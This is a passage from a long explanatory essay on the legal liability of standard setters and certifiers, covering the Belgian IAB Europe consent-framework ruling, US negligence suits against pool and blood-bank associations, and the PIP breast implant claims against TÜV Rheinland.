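| Question | Authority, 2022 | Brussels Court of Appeal, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a TC String personal data? | Yes, but without a proper investigation | Yes, for the court's own reasons |
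| Should the Belgian authority lead the case? | Yes, but without adequate reasons | Yes, for the court's own reasons |
| Is IAB Europe a joint controller for TC Strings? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it one for processing entirely under OpenRTB? | Yes in one passage, no in another | Not shown |
| Fine | €250,000 | €250,000 |

IAB Europe (2025) announced that the court had annulled the 2022 decision and confirmed IAB Europe's "limited role". In *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025), the Belgian Data Protection Authority emphasised that the court had endorsed its reasoning and confirmed the breaches and the fine. The complainants' lawyers, Debusseré and Roex, insisted in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court had not annulled the decision.

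Each account is partly right. The court did use the word "annuls", and the authority accepts that the decision was annulled on procedural grounds, so Debusseré and Roex overstate their point. But the annulment covered two findings that the court immediately made again, and it did not affect whether IAB Europe had broken the law. IAB Europe lost on the TC String, but its real success was on OpenRTB, where it avoided a much larger liability. Townsend Feehan, its chief executive, told AdExchanger, in *The Legality Of RTB In Europe Has Been Settled*, that "the scary thing" had been the prospect of joint responsibility for every use of the data.

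The findings on security may matter most to other organisations that run a standard. Accused of weak safeguards, IAB Europe pointed to its contracts, which forbade participants to falsify strings. The court held that a contract could not be enough, because if it were, the GDPR's separate duty to take technical and organisational measures would have no practical effect. IAB Europe tested each consent platform's software only once, before admission, and could not check whether an individual string was genuine. A controller must also be able to demonstrate its compliance, so IAB Europe had to produce evidence that the safeguards worked, and it produced none that satisfied the court.

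### A small fine and a lost remedy

Johnny Ryan, one of the complainants, said after the judgment that the consent system deceived "hundreds of millions of Europeans" (MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025)). Even if it had reached only 100 million people, the fine would be a quarter of a cent per person. Divided among the 953 vendors on the list in October 2026, it would be about €262 each. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million for breaches of its basic principles, and more for companies with very large turnovers. IAB Europe paid 1.25% of that €20 million.

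The authority had reasons to set a modest fine. A fine has to be proportionate to the offender's means as well as to the breach, and it found negligence, not intent. IAB Europe had known that participants might tamper with the strings and had done too little about it. But tying a fine to the offender's means is awkward when the offender is a trade association. Google and Microsoft had seats on IAB Europe's board, and their revenue seems to have played no part in setting the fine.

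The orders could have cost IAB Europe far more than the fine. At €5,000 a day, the penalties for a 50-day delay would have equalled the fine. The decision's practical effect therefore depended largely on the action plan.

IAB Europe submitted its plan on 1 April 2022, and the authority approved every point on 11 January 2023, which started the six-month period. IAB Europe then appealed against the approval. It explains in an FAQ (2025), hosted by the French industry body Alliance Digitale, that the plan was based on the authority being right about IAB Europe's role. The Court of Justice was still considering that question, and IAB Europe did not want to rebuild the framework and then have to reverse the changes. The authority agreed to suspend the deadline.

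The narrower ruling of May 2025 then undermined the plan. Some of the orders easily fit IAB Europe's limited role, such as those to find a legal basis for the TC String, protect it from tampering and appoint a data protection officer. The ban on legitimate interest is harder to justify given that role, because vendors rely on legitimate interest mainly for what they do after reading the string. The order to assess the framework's effect on OpenRTB raises a similar problem.

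On 7 January 2026 the Brussels court annulled the approval. According to IAB Europe (2026), the court found that the authority had approved measures that went beyond IAB Europe's responsibility and had not first heard IAB Europe's views. The complainants also challenged the approval, arguing that the authority should have involved them, but lost. PPC Land reports that the authority had to pay €1,883.72 in costs.

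The authority must now make a new decision that reflects the narrower role. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so, although it has named advertising technology as an enforcement priority for 2026 to 2028. The fine stands, and so do the orders as far as they concern the TCF. Nearly five years after the authority ordered the changes, the six-month period is not running because there is no approved plan.

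IAB Europe made some of the changes voluntarily. According to its FAQ, one of the measures it took from the action plan was to stop allowing legitimate interest as a legal basis for personalisation. It also abandoned the shared cookie and added a "special purpose" for recording privacy choices, which it hoped would help participants establish a legal basis for the TC String. No court has reviewed whether that works, because the May 2025 judgment covered only version 2.0.

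The case thus probably did more through pressure than through its final orders. The most useful reform for users was the end of legitimate interest as a legal basis for profiling, which IAB Europe adopted while the appeal was pending. The courts' later view of IAB Europe's role suggests that the authority might not have been able to compel this change. But because the change was voluntary, IAB Europe chose how far to go, and vendors can still claim legitimate interest for six other purposes that the authority's original order would have covered.

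### What adopters still owe, and who can still sue

The judgment penalised only IAB Europe, and in that narrow sense Feehan was right to tell AdExchanger that publishers and vendors using the TCF "need change nothing". But the court held that these participants are also joint controllers of the TC String. The GDPR requires joint controllers to agree openly on who does what, and the court found no such arrangement between IAB Europe and the participants. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law expects that an arrangement among so many companies will be difficult to set up and may make cookie notices even longer.

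Each publisher and vendor also remains responsible for its own later use of the data. Following the TCF does not supply a valid legal basis if the consent recorded in the string was defective, and it does not excuse a vendor that ignores a refusal. DLA Piper points out that national authorities still have to decide case by case whether a company has broken the law. Because the framework has thousands of participants across Europe, correcting a fault they all share through individual cases is slow.

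Users have received no compensation from the Belgian proceedings. The complainants could not recover their legal costs, because they had only intervened in a dispute between IAB Europe and the authority. They and others can still bring civil claims, because the GDPR lets people who have suffered damage from a breach seek compensation from any controller involved. A user could therefore sue IAB Europe over the TC String, but damage would be difficult to prove, since most people object to the profiling rather than to the record of their choices.

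A claim about the profiling would have to rely on ordinary national law instead. The Court of Justice allowed for this when it limited IAB Europe's responsibility as a controller "without prejudice to any civil liability" under national law. A user could argue that IAB Europe was at fault for writing a standard that invited unlawful profiling. The user would also have to show that the standard caused the harm, and the evidence of widespread unlawful tracking outside the TCF would help IAB Europe's defence.

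### Does the ruling deter people from writing standards?

IAB Europe warned during the case that treating it as a controller would have grave consequences for standard setters everywhere. Van Quathem argued after the ruling that the decision could affect industry bodies' ability to develop standards. Part of the complaint is that IAB Europe had no fair warning. Feehan said that in years of discussions with regulators, the idea that IAB Europe was a controller had never come up. In the Digiday interview *‘It was surprising’*, she argued that the authority should have issued guidance on the TCF's content, and that choosing enforcement instead had made it "imperative to find IAB Europe to be a data controller of something".

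She has a point about the law's structure. A regulator that can fine only controllers and processors has a reason to stretch those categories when the fault lies in a standard. Guidance might have produced a better framework sooner, but it would not have bound IAB Europe and would have left past breaches without consequence.

Rossi and Keller (2025), in *Are internet standard developing organisations data controllers under the GDPR?*, take the wider danger seriously but conclude that the facts of the case are too specific for the ruling to apply to all organisations that develop internet standards. The elements of the Court's test support this conclusion. The Internet Engineering Task Force, for example, publishes many of the internet's basic specifications, which anyone may implement without registering or paying, and it cannot suspend a company that implements them badly. IAB Europe, by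 contrast, kept a list of approved vendors, charged participants a fee, told them how to handle a particular kind of personal data and could expel them. An industry body that runs a similar scheme therefore has much more reason to worry than one that only publishes a document. The ruling also has no direct bearing on standards that do not involve personal data.

A more serious problem is that the test may discourage supervision. IAB Europe's powers to demand records and suspend participants counted as evidence of control, so another body might reduce its legal risk by publishing a standard and not enforcing it, which would leave users worse off. The incentive is less clear for a body that already runs a framework, because the Brussels court also faulted IAB Europe for checking too little. Such a body could escape the duty to supervise only by giving up much of its influence over the industry,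 which its members may not want.

IAB Europe itself has so far shown little sign of being deterred. Feehan called its new liability "manageable" and the effect on the market "negligible", and the association has continued to update the TCF since the May 2025 judgment. This is weak evidence about other organisations, because those that quietly decide not to write a standard can't be counted.

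## Swimming pools and donated blood: negligence claims against US standard setters

IAB Europe had to answer for its framework because European data protection law applies to anyone who counts as a controller. Someone who breaks their neck in a swimming pool in the United States has no such statute and usually has to sue for negligence. The claim fails at the outset unless a judge accepts that the standard setter owed a duty of care to a person it had never met, and most judges have refused to accept this. The best-known exceptions involve two trade associations, for the swimming pool industry and for blood banks.

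### The diving board

The National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI) represented American makers and sellers of swimming pools, and had published voluntary safety standards since 1959. It sorted home pools into types and specified which diving equipment suited each. NSPI allowed a "jump board" on a Type II pool, which had to be at least 7 feet 6 inches deep at its deepest point. Beyond that point, the floor sloped up towards the shallow end, and a diver who travelled too far forward could hit the slope.

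By 1971 the industry was worried about lawsuits. One NSPI official told its national convention that lawyers would eventually "want to look at the standards makers". According to Judge Schultheis's opinion in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc* (2000), NSPI hired the research firm Arthur D. Little in 1973 to run diving tests. Richard Stone, who wrote the firm's report in June 1974, concluded that at any practical depth the water alone would not reliably slow a diver from a one-metre board before they hit the bottom.

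An NSPI subcommittee reasoned that divers must be protecting themselves by steering upwards with their hands and arms, since very few got hurt. NSPI therefore kept the standard and sent its members a brochure on steering up to hand out with their products. In 1982 a consulting engineer urged NSPI to ban jump boards from Type II pools, but it did not. Around the same time, it told consumers in a bulletin that fewer than 5% of diving accidents happened at the deep end and that the answer was better training.

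In 1991 Shawn Meneely, aged 16, was visiting a friend whose grandfather owned a pool with a jump board. He dived in, drew in his arms and legs, and hit the slope head first. The impact paralysed him from the neck down. The board was labelled for Type II pools under NSPI's 1972 specifications. The owner had bought the board in 1974, after NSPI received Stone's report. A jury set Meneely's damages at $11 million and NSPI's share at 60%, or $6.6 million, and the Washington Court of Appeals upheld the verdict.

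The evidence that NSPI had been careless was stronger than the evidence that it had caused the injury. The pool was not quite a Type II pool. It was three inches deeper than the minimum, but its slope was steeper and ended three feet closer to the diving board. The contractor who dug it in 1965 had not used NSPI's specifications, and the shop that supplied the new board had matched it to the old one without measuring the pool. But Meneely's experts testified that the slope matched a Type II pool at the point where he hit it. There was also evidence that NSPI could have used national lists of pool owners to warn them directly. The appeal court held that this was enough to support the jury's finding.

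### How a volunteer acquires a duty

American law does not generally require anyone to help a stranger. But under the voluntary undertaking rule, a person who chooses to help must use reasonable care, and may be liable if their carelessness makes things worse. In the leading Washington case, an avalanche expert told a state employee that some cabins were in danger. The employee led the expert to believe that he would warn the owners, but then indicated to their estate agent that there was no danger. The employee had no obligation to get involved, but once he did, the expert had no reason to warn the owners himself.

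A standard setter's help reaches the public through somebody else. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, covers this situation. It applies when someone provides a service to another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third. If the provider is careless and the third person suffers physical harm as a result, the provider is liable if one of three further conditions holds:

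- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the provider had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third
- the harm occurred because somebody relied on the service.

In the pool cases, NSPI provided the standard to builders, and the third person was the diver.

The Alabama Supreme Court applied this rule to NSPI in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990). Kenneth Halpern had bought a house in Mobile with a pool built in 1981. In May 1988 he broke his neck diving from its board, and he died about eight and a half months later. Unlike the pool in *Meneely*, this one met NSPI's standard. An expert for Halpern's estate said it was still too small for safe diving from that board. The trial judge had dismissed the claim without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

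The court reasoned that NSPI had no obligation to write a standard, but had to take care once it chose to write one. Halpern could not have relied on the standard because he had never heard of it, but it would be enough if the builder had relied on it. In the standard, NSPI had promised to study "the needs of the consumer" and had named safety as one of its basic considerations, so the court concluded that it could foresee that a careless standard might hurt consumers. The ruling established only that NSPI owed a duty, and left the trial court to decide whether it had been careless.

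NSPI had won a similar case in New Jersey three years earlier. In *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), a man who had dived into shallow water argued that NSPI should have warned people of the danger. The judge saw NSPI as a forum whose standards recorded a consensus among its members, and which had no power to make anyone follow them. The Alabama judges thought they might have reached the same result on those facts, since the claim was not about anything in the standard, but they rejected the reasoning. In their view, an association must take care when it writes a safety standard for consumers, even if the standard records a consensus among members it does not control.

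*Meneely* is narrower than *King*. In *King*, the Alabama court held that NSPI owed a duty as soon as it undertook to write the standard. In *Meneely*, the Washington court held that a standard setter owes a duty when it learns that its standard creates a risk and then neither changes the standard nor warns anyone. The Washington court also had better evidence of reliance. The presidents of the companies that made the board and the pool's liner both testified that they relied on NSPI's standards. A member that stopped recommending its boards for Type II pools would have lost business to its competitors, and the court concluded that members followed the standard "out of economic imperative".

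Heidt (2010), in *Damned for Their Judgment*, reports that NSPI filed for bankruptcy after the *Meneely* judgment, emerged briefly in March 2000 and filed again that summer. By the autumn of 2002 it faced more than $50 million in damages. It emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 as the Association of Pool and Spa Professionals and set up a separate organisation to develop standards. Insurance would have been little help, because the usual liability policies for associations exclude bodily injury, which is the harm that a bad safety standard is most likely to cause.

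### Two transfusions in 1984

The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB) had far more power over its industry than NSPI did. In the early 1980s its members collected about half of the nation's blood. The AABB inspected and accredited them and wrote their standards, which the director of one New Jersey blood bank called "basically the Bible of the blood center".

At the start of 1983 nobody could test blood for HIV, because researchers had not yet identified the virus. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, already suspected that transfusions could spread AIDS. They proposed "surrogate testing", or screening donors for a hepatitis B antibody that was common among the groups most at risk of AIDS. In a CDC study, 88% of gay men with AIDS and every drug injector with AIDS tested positive for the antibody. The scientists expected about 5% of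 healthy people outside the high-risk groups to test positive.

The AABB and other blood organisations opposed the proposal at a meeting in January 1983, arguing that it would cost too much and waste too much good blood. Joseph Bove, who chaired the AABB's committee on diseases spread by transfusion, was less confident in private. In December 1982 he wrote that his "current best guess" was that blood could spread the disease, and in a report in January 1983 he wrote that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time". But in a press release that March, he assured the public that blood banks were taking "every precaution".

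William Snyder received infected platelets during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. A baby known in court as N.N.V. received infected blood during heart surgery in San Diego that December. Both sued the AABB over its advice to blood banks in 1983 and 1984.

After an eight-week trial, a jury found the AABB negligent for not recommending surrogate testing and assigned it 30% of Snyder's $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to one in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), with Justice Pollock writing for the majority. In N.N.V.'s case, the judge dismissed the claim against the AABB before trial. A California appeal court upheld the dismissal in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), with Presiding Justice Kremer writing for the majority.

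| | *Snyder* (New Jersey) | *N.N.V.* (California) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the AABB have to foresee? | That transfusions could spread AIDS | That the proposed measures would reduce the spread |
| Did the state rely on the AABB? | Yes, and this supported a duty | Yes, but the court drew no duty from it |
| Did others rely on its advice? | Yes, and the AABB had invited them to | Perhaps, but this did not settle the matter |
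| Would different advice have helped? | The jury could find that it would | The claimant offered only speculation |
| Would a duty harm scientific debate? | Not enough to outweigh the danger to patients | Yes, and this counted against a duty |

### What separated the two courts

Both courts treated foreseeability as important, but they asked different questions about it. Pollock asked whether the AABB should have foreseen that a transfusion could transmit AIDS. By 1984 it clearly should have, since a leading medical journal had published 18 such cases that January. Kremer objected that the real issue was whether the AABB could have foreseen that surrogate testing would help, because it had already taken some precautions on the assumption that transfusions could spread the disease.

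The evidence for using hepatitis B tests to screen donated blood for AIDS was mixed. A San Francisco blood bank had found that positive tests did not match local AIDS rates, partly because hepatitis B was common in Chinese neighbourhoods where AIDS was rare. Some experts feared that people at risk would give blood just to get tested, bringing more infected blood into the supply. One witness estimated that testing might have prevented about 21% of cases.

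The test's value also depended on how common infection was. About 3 million Americans received transfusions each year. Reported cases in 1983 suggested that roughly 1 in 100,000 of them caught AIDS, but an expert in *N.N.V.* put the risk at 1 in 10,000. If testing prevented 21% of cases, it would have spared about 6 people a year at the lower rate and 63 at the higher one. It would also have rejected about 5% of healthy donors.

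It is unclear when experts first arrived at the higher estimate, so the AABB may not have known of it. But the AABB had reason to distrust the lower rate, because the CDC's scientists had warned that the disease took a long time to appear and that undiscovered cases probably far outnumbered the reported ones. An Institute of Medicine committee concluded in 1995 that it would have been reasonable to require the test from January 1983.

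In New Jersey, it mattered a great deal that the state had delegated public power to the AABB. The state's health department required blood banks to meet the AABB's standards on donors' medical histories and physical examinations, and accepted the association's inspection reports in place of its own. A bank that failed the AABB's inspection on medical histories could lose its licence. The association argued that it should not be liable to private individuals because of its role in setting public policy. Pollock disagreed, noting that the association was not accountable to the public, had made its decision in closed meetings and represented members with a financial interest in the outcome. He said that giving it a government agency's immunity would grant it "power without responsibility".

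But delegated power cannot fully explain the different results, because California had also written the AABB's standards into its law on blood banks. Kremer mentioned this but gave it no weight in deciding whether there was a duty.

The facts about reliance differed more. Patients cannot check donated blood themselves, and Pollock found that the AABB had encouraged patients, blood banks and hospitals to trust its procedures. Snyder's blood bank had only a part-time medical director, who testified that it would have used a laboratory test if the AABB had recommended one. In the California case, the San Diego blood bank had ignored the AABB's advice on another matter by letting patients choose their own donors. N.N.V. also had no evidence that the infected donor would have failed a surrogate test. Both facts weakened the claim that the AABB's advice had caused the infection, but neither showed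 that the AABB had no duty to take care in giving that advice.

The courts disagreed most sharply about policy. Kremer thought that liability for taking the wrong side in a scientific debate would make associations either adopt doubtful standards too quickly or avoid setting them. Three years earlier, Pollock had rejected similar warnings, writing that associations should not be immune when they "stubbornly reject persuasive evidence". Both were predicting how associations would behave. New Jersey still relied on the AABB's standards in 1996, six years after an appeal court first allowed Snyder's negligence claim to proceed. This is weak evidence that the threat of liability did not stop the association from setting standards.

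### Duty, breach and good faith

Judges on both courts wrote separately to propose middle positions. Justice Garibaldi, dissenting in *Snyder*, accepted that the AABB owed patients a duty but would have made it liable only for bad faith or malice. The law protects government agencies from lawsuits over difficult decisions of this kind, because a jury that knows the outcome may judge them too harshly. Garibaldi thought a private body doing similar work needed some of that protection. But she opposed complete immunity for the AABB, because it also lobbied for its industry and could profit from a bad decision.

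Garibaldi stressed that no government agency had recommended surrogate testing either. This is good evidence that the AABB's position was reasonable, but the agencies' views were not fully independent of the association's. The Institute of Medicine found that the Food and Drug Administration, which licensed blood banks, had been "too reliant" on analyses from industry members of its advisory committee. But the CDC never recommended the test either, although some of its scientists had proposed it.

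In California, Judge Amos argued in a separate opinion in *N.N.V.* that the AABB owed patients a duty but had not breached it, because the science was still unsettled. He accused the majority of confusing duty with breach. Without a duty, he wrote, the AABB would not even have had to recommend the real HIV test when it became available in 1985. He overstated the majority's position, which covered only choices made in good faith while experts still disagreed.

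Amos is more persuasive on the general point. Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to find that an association acted reasonably, but not to say that it had no duty to act reasonably. The majority could not separate the two questions either, since its rule protects an association only if it acted in good faith, and a court has to examine the association's conduct to decide that. On this point the two courts may have considered different evidence. Pollock quoted Bove's private memos at length, but they do not appear in the main text of the California opinion.

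In California, no court held anyone liable for N.N.V.'s infection. The doctors won because the family had sued too late, and a jury cleared a nurse whom the parents had accused of not passing on a request about donors. The San Diego blood bank won because N.N.V. could not show that it had fallen below its profession's standard of care.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owner could not defend itself by showing that it had followed the custom of its trade. California gave medical professionals, including blood banks, much more protection by barring experts from testifying that the whole profession should have acted differently. The blood bank could therefore defend itself by showing that it had followed the profession's practice, which the AABB had helped to set, and the AABB could reply that it owed the patient no duty.

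### The majority rule and its limits

Most American courts side with California, and the best evidence of this comes from judges who did not. The Alabama judges in *King* listed seven earlier rulings that NSPI had cited against a duty, and Amos acknowledged that courts had been reluctant to hold non-profit trade associations liable. Bexis lists more than a dozen decisions in favour of associations, but the list calls for some caution. Bexis writes from the defence side, describes the blood-bank rulings as the only precedents against the associations in *DeLong*, and mentions neither *King* nor *Meneely*.

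Courts that find no duty usually reason that the association did not control the manufacturer. In *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises* (1985), an exploding tyre had killed a man, and a New York court considered a claim against an association that published tyre dimensions. The court said the association's only products were its publications and that it had no authority over what manufacturers made. In *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co.* (1999), a collapsing roof truss injured construction workers in Illinois. The court found no duty because the trade association's recommendations on trusses were advisory and it could not enforce them.

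Three recent federal decisions follow similar reasoning. In *DeLong v. American Home Furnishings Alliance* (2020), the case about tipping furniture, the judge regarded the manufacturer as primarily responsible for any harm its product caused. The judge also held that the voluntary undertaking rule does not create "a broad duty to the public".

In *City of Charleston v. Joint Commission* (2020), local governments sued a hospital accreditor, claiming that its standards on prescribing drugs had left them with costs such as health care and emergency services. The judge distinguished *Snyder* because the claimants had not shown that hospitals had to comply strictly with the standards to keep their accreditation. The case is less relevant to injured individuals, because the claimants had lost money rather than suffered physical harm. Doctors also decided each prescription themselves.

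The 2021 ruling on talcum powder is harder to reconcile with *Snyder*. A federal court in New Jersey held that a cosmetics trade association owed consumers no duty, although it published testing standards and ran an expert committee on ingredient safety. The court treated the association's public safety statements as aspirations, whereas in *Snyder* Pollock had treated the AABB's reassurances as an invitation to rely on it. The main difference is that the cosmetics association could not stop a company from using an ingredient, while a blood bank that failed the AABB's inspection could lose its licence.

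A standard setter's lack of control over manufacturers is a good defence when a manufacturer ignores the standard, but a less convincing one when the manufacturer does exactly what the standard recommends and somebody gets hurt. Reed Smith (2000), a law firm, asked whether an association should face negligence claims when its members adopt its standard "without compulsion". NSPI could not compel anyone to follow its standard, but its members still felt they had to. Even Heidt, who opposes liability for standard setters, concedes that courts have imposed duties on the basis of influence alone. For example, a California court held that a radio station owed a duty to other road users after it encouraged its listeners to race to a location and one of them caused a crash.

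Courts are also more willing to find a duty when an association vouches for a particular product. In *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group* (1994), an association of plumbing officials had kept a manufacturer's plastic pipes on its approved list after finding them defective. Building inspectors would not accept unlisted pipes, so the association had great practical power over what consumers could buy. A California appeal court held that it owed those consumers a duty. Kremer distinguished the case in *N.N.V.* because the AABB had used professional judgement to recommend a general standard, and nobody accused it of wrongly approving a particular blood bank.

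An association is most likely to owe a duty if it inspects or approves, if the state relies on its work, or if it encourages the public to trust it. As with IAB Europe, the risk of liability could discourage associations from supervising their members. *Meneely* partly offsets this effect, because NSPI was liable once it knew about the danger, even though it neither inspected pools nor punished anyone for breaking its rules.

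### The case for a privilege

Heidt argues that courts should dismiss negligence claims against standard setters, or at least give them a "qualified privilege". Under this privilege, a claimant would have to allege that the organisation wrote its standard in bad faith, and produce evidence of this to get a trial. Victims could still sue the companies that built or sold the product.

The argument is partly that safety standards involve unavoidable trade-offs. A deeper pool makes a diver less likely to hit the bottom but a swimmer more likely to drown. One jury might therefore find a standard setter negligent for allowing shallow pools, and after it revises the standard, another might find it negligent for requiring deep ones. Manufacturers already face this problem, since a stiffer car door can protect people in a side collision but make a frontal collision worse. Heidt sees this as a reason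 not to put standard setters in the same position.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. Jurors see a paralysed diver in the courtroom but not the swimmers who would have drowned in a deeper pool. They also have less information and less time than the committee that wrote the standard. No jury can find the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission negligent for how it balances the same risks.

Heidt also describes the information in a standard as a public good, something many people benefit from without paying for it. An association receives only a small part of the benefit when its standard prevents injuries, but if it is liable for negligence, it may have to pay for injuries across a whole industry. It may therefore write fewer standards than society needs. The effect could be large, since about 700 American organisations had issued more than 93,000 standards by 1996.

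These arguments fit *Meneely* poorly, though they are serious and NSPI's bankruptcy supports the last one. NSPI could have withdrawn its approval of jump boards on Type II pools without making the pools deeper, so it did not have to choose between broken necks and drownings. Heidt says a pool would need to be over 22 feet deep to remove the risk completely. NSPI's 1982 bulletin also gives that figure, but as the distance a body travels before it slows down enough, which is not the same as depth when a diver enters at an angle.

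NSPI's better argument was that a running dive from the side of the pool could be just as dangerous. If so, banning jump boards would have prevented fewer injuries than Meneely's lawyers might suggest. But that did not justify continuing to tell manufacturers that the board was suitable, or leaving pool owners without a clear warning.

Stone delivered his report 17 years before Meneely's dive, and the consulting engineer recommended a ban nine years before it, so hindsight was not the main problem either. The jury did know that steering up had failed to protect this diver. But NSPI had inferred from the low number of injuries that divers steered up, and it had no good reason to expect that a teenage guest would have read a brochure handed out with pool products.

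The public good argument is strongest against a broad rule like Alabama's, under which any injured user might challenge the drafting of a standard. It is weaker against the Washington rule, because society wants associations to produce and share safety information, and NSPI was liable largely for failing to act on important information it had obtained or to warn consumers adequately.

Heidt's assurance that victims can still sue builders and sellers also has limits. He cites *The T.J. Hooper* for the principle that following an industry standard is no defence, but that principle did not help N.N.V. against the San Diego blood bank. He also notes that local pool builders may have too little insurance to cover a catastrophic injury.

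Whether Meneely could have won under a privilege depends on what counts as bad faith. If it means dishonesty, he might have lost, because NSPI's committee may have sincerely believed that divers would steer up. If it includes carrying on despite strong evidence of serious danger, he would have had a good case. But he would have had to allege bad faith at the start, before he could demand NSPI's internal documents, which are where a claimant is most likely to find something like Stone's report.

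The Washington rule might also discourage an association that fears being sued from commissioning safety studies, since the study NSPI paid for became some of the best evidence against it. Courts can reduce this incentive by asking what an association should have known as well as what it did know, as the New Jersey court did in *Snyder*. That gives juries more room for the hindsight that worries Heidt, but if only actual knowledge counted, an association could avoid liability by never testing its own standard.

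## Breast implants and website privacy seals: certificates that vouched for the unsafe

A certifier vouches for a particular firm, whereas the swimming pool institute and the blood bank association had not approved the particular pool or unit of blood that hurt the claimant. Verbruggen points out that a certificate gives a single verdict on compliance without the details, so people who rely on it cannot tell how much checking was done. In two well-documented cases, the certifier had checked much less than they probably assumed. One involved a German inspection company and a French maker of breast implants, and the other an American organisation that sold privacy seals to websites.

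### The wrong gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), in the south of France, made silicone breast implants and sold them around the world. Its approved design used a medical gel from an American supplier, NuSil, but PIP began using a cheap, home-made gel instead. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, records that PIP started using the unapproved gel in October 2002.

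On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory and discovered the substitution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. He died in 2019.

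Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reports that nearly a million implants were sold between 2001 and 2010 and puts the number of victims at 400,000, most of them in Latin America. Not all of those implants contained the wrong gel, since sales began before the fraud. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants had them removed, and by 2015, 7,500 had had problems such as leaking gel, infection or inflammation.

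### What TÜV Rheinland had to check

Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, PIP needed a CE mark to sell its implants. To get one, it needed approval from a "notified body", an organisation, often a private company, that an EU country has authorised to check manufacturers. Manufacturers choose and pay their own notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants. It first approved the system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also examined the design file and certified the design in March 2004. It did not test any implants. Its auditors inspected PIP's premises 13 times between October 1997 and January 2010 and never reported a breach of the rules.

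PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its employees hid the unapproved gel before each visit. The company also deleted purchases of that gel from its computer records. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), PIP also gave the auditors extensive production documents that named only the approved gel. An audit that compares a company's procedures with its paperwork is poorly suited to detecting this kind of falsification.

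But PIP had not falsified its records of NuSil gel purchases, so its accounts showed those purchases falling sharply from 2002 and stopping in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department during their visits from November 2004 to February 2009. Some of them told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

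### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the scandal broke. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) recounts. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the directive required of a notified body and whether its duties were meant to protect patients.

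The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled on 16 February that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. The directive allowed unannounced visits but did not require them routinely.

If there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, however, the notified body must take "all the steps necessary" to fulfil its obligations. The Cour de cassation has since read this to mean that a certifier with such evidence must check the devices, check the records of raw material purchases or visit unannounced.

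In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the notified body's role is to protect the patients who receive the device. This helps claimants argue that the body owed them a duty, the ground on which most of the American claims failed. But the court left it to national law to decide when a notified body that culpably fails in its role must compensate them. National rules may not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones, or make them practically impossible to win. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, conclude that the question of direct liability went straight back to the national courts.

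The ruling also left a practical difficulty, because a certifier must investigate once it has a warning but may get that warning only by investigating. The French and German cases depended largely on whether TÜV Rheinland had been warned.

### Opposite results in France and Germany

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim on 22 June 2017 (DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017)). TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 dismissals by 37 German regional and higher regional courts, and says the last pending German claim failed for good in autumn 2023. According to the company, these courts concluded that it had done its duty as a notified body and could not have detected the fraud. It says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

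In France, several distributors and several hundred patients sued in the commercial court in Toulon, which held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). About 1,700 women were due €3,400 each. In July 2015 an appeal court cleared the company, and women who had received money had to pay it back (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). A parliamentary exchange published by the Assemblée nationale describes bailiffs recovering the payments.

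The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in October 2018. It faulted the appeal court for not asking whether PIP's accounts would have shown that the company was buying far too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it sold.

Meanwhile, a much larger group had won in Toulon, where the commercial court awarded 20,000 women a provisional €3,000 each in January 2017, or €60 million in total (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Prothèses mammaires PIP*). In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence announced that it had upheld the awards for 13,456 women, worth about €40 million (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not show that they had the model TÜV Rheinland had certified.

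TÜV Rheinland appealed, and on 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation made the finding of fault final. It accepted that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that should have led to an unannounced visit. Auditors would then have found the gel in plain sight, because PIP's employees hid it only when they expected an audit. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would also have been enough to catch PIP. The court held TÜV Rheinland's French sister company liable too, because its auditors had taken part in the inspections.

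| | France | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
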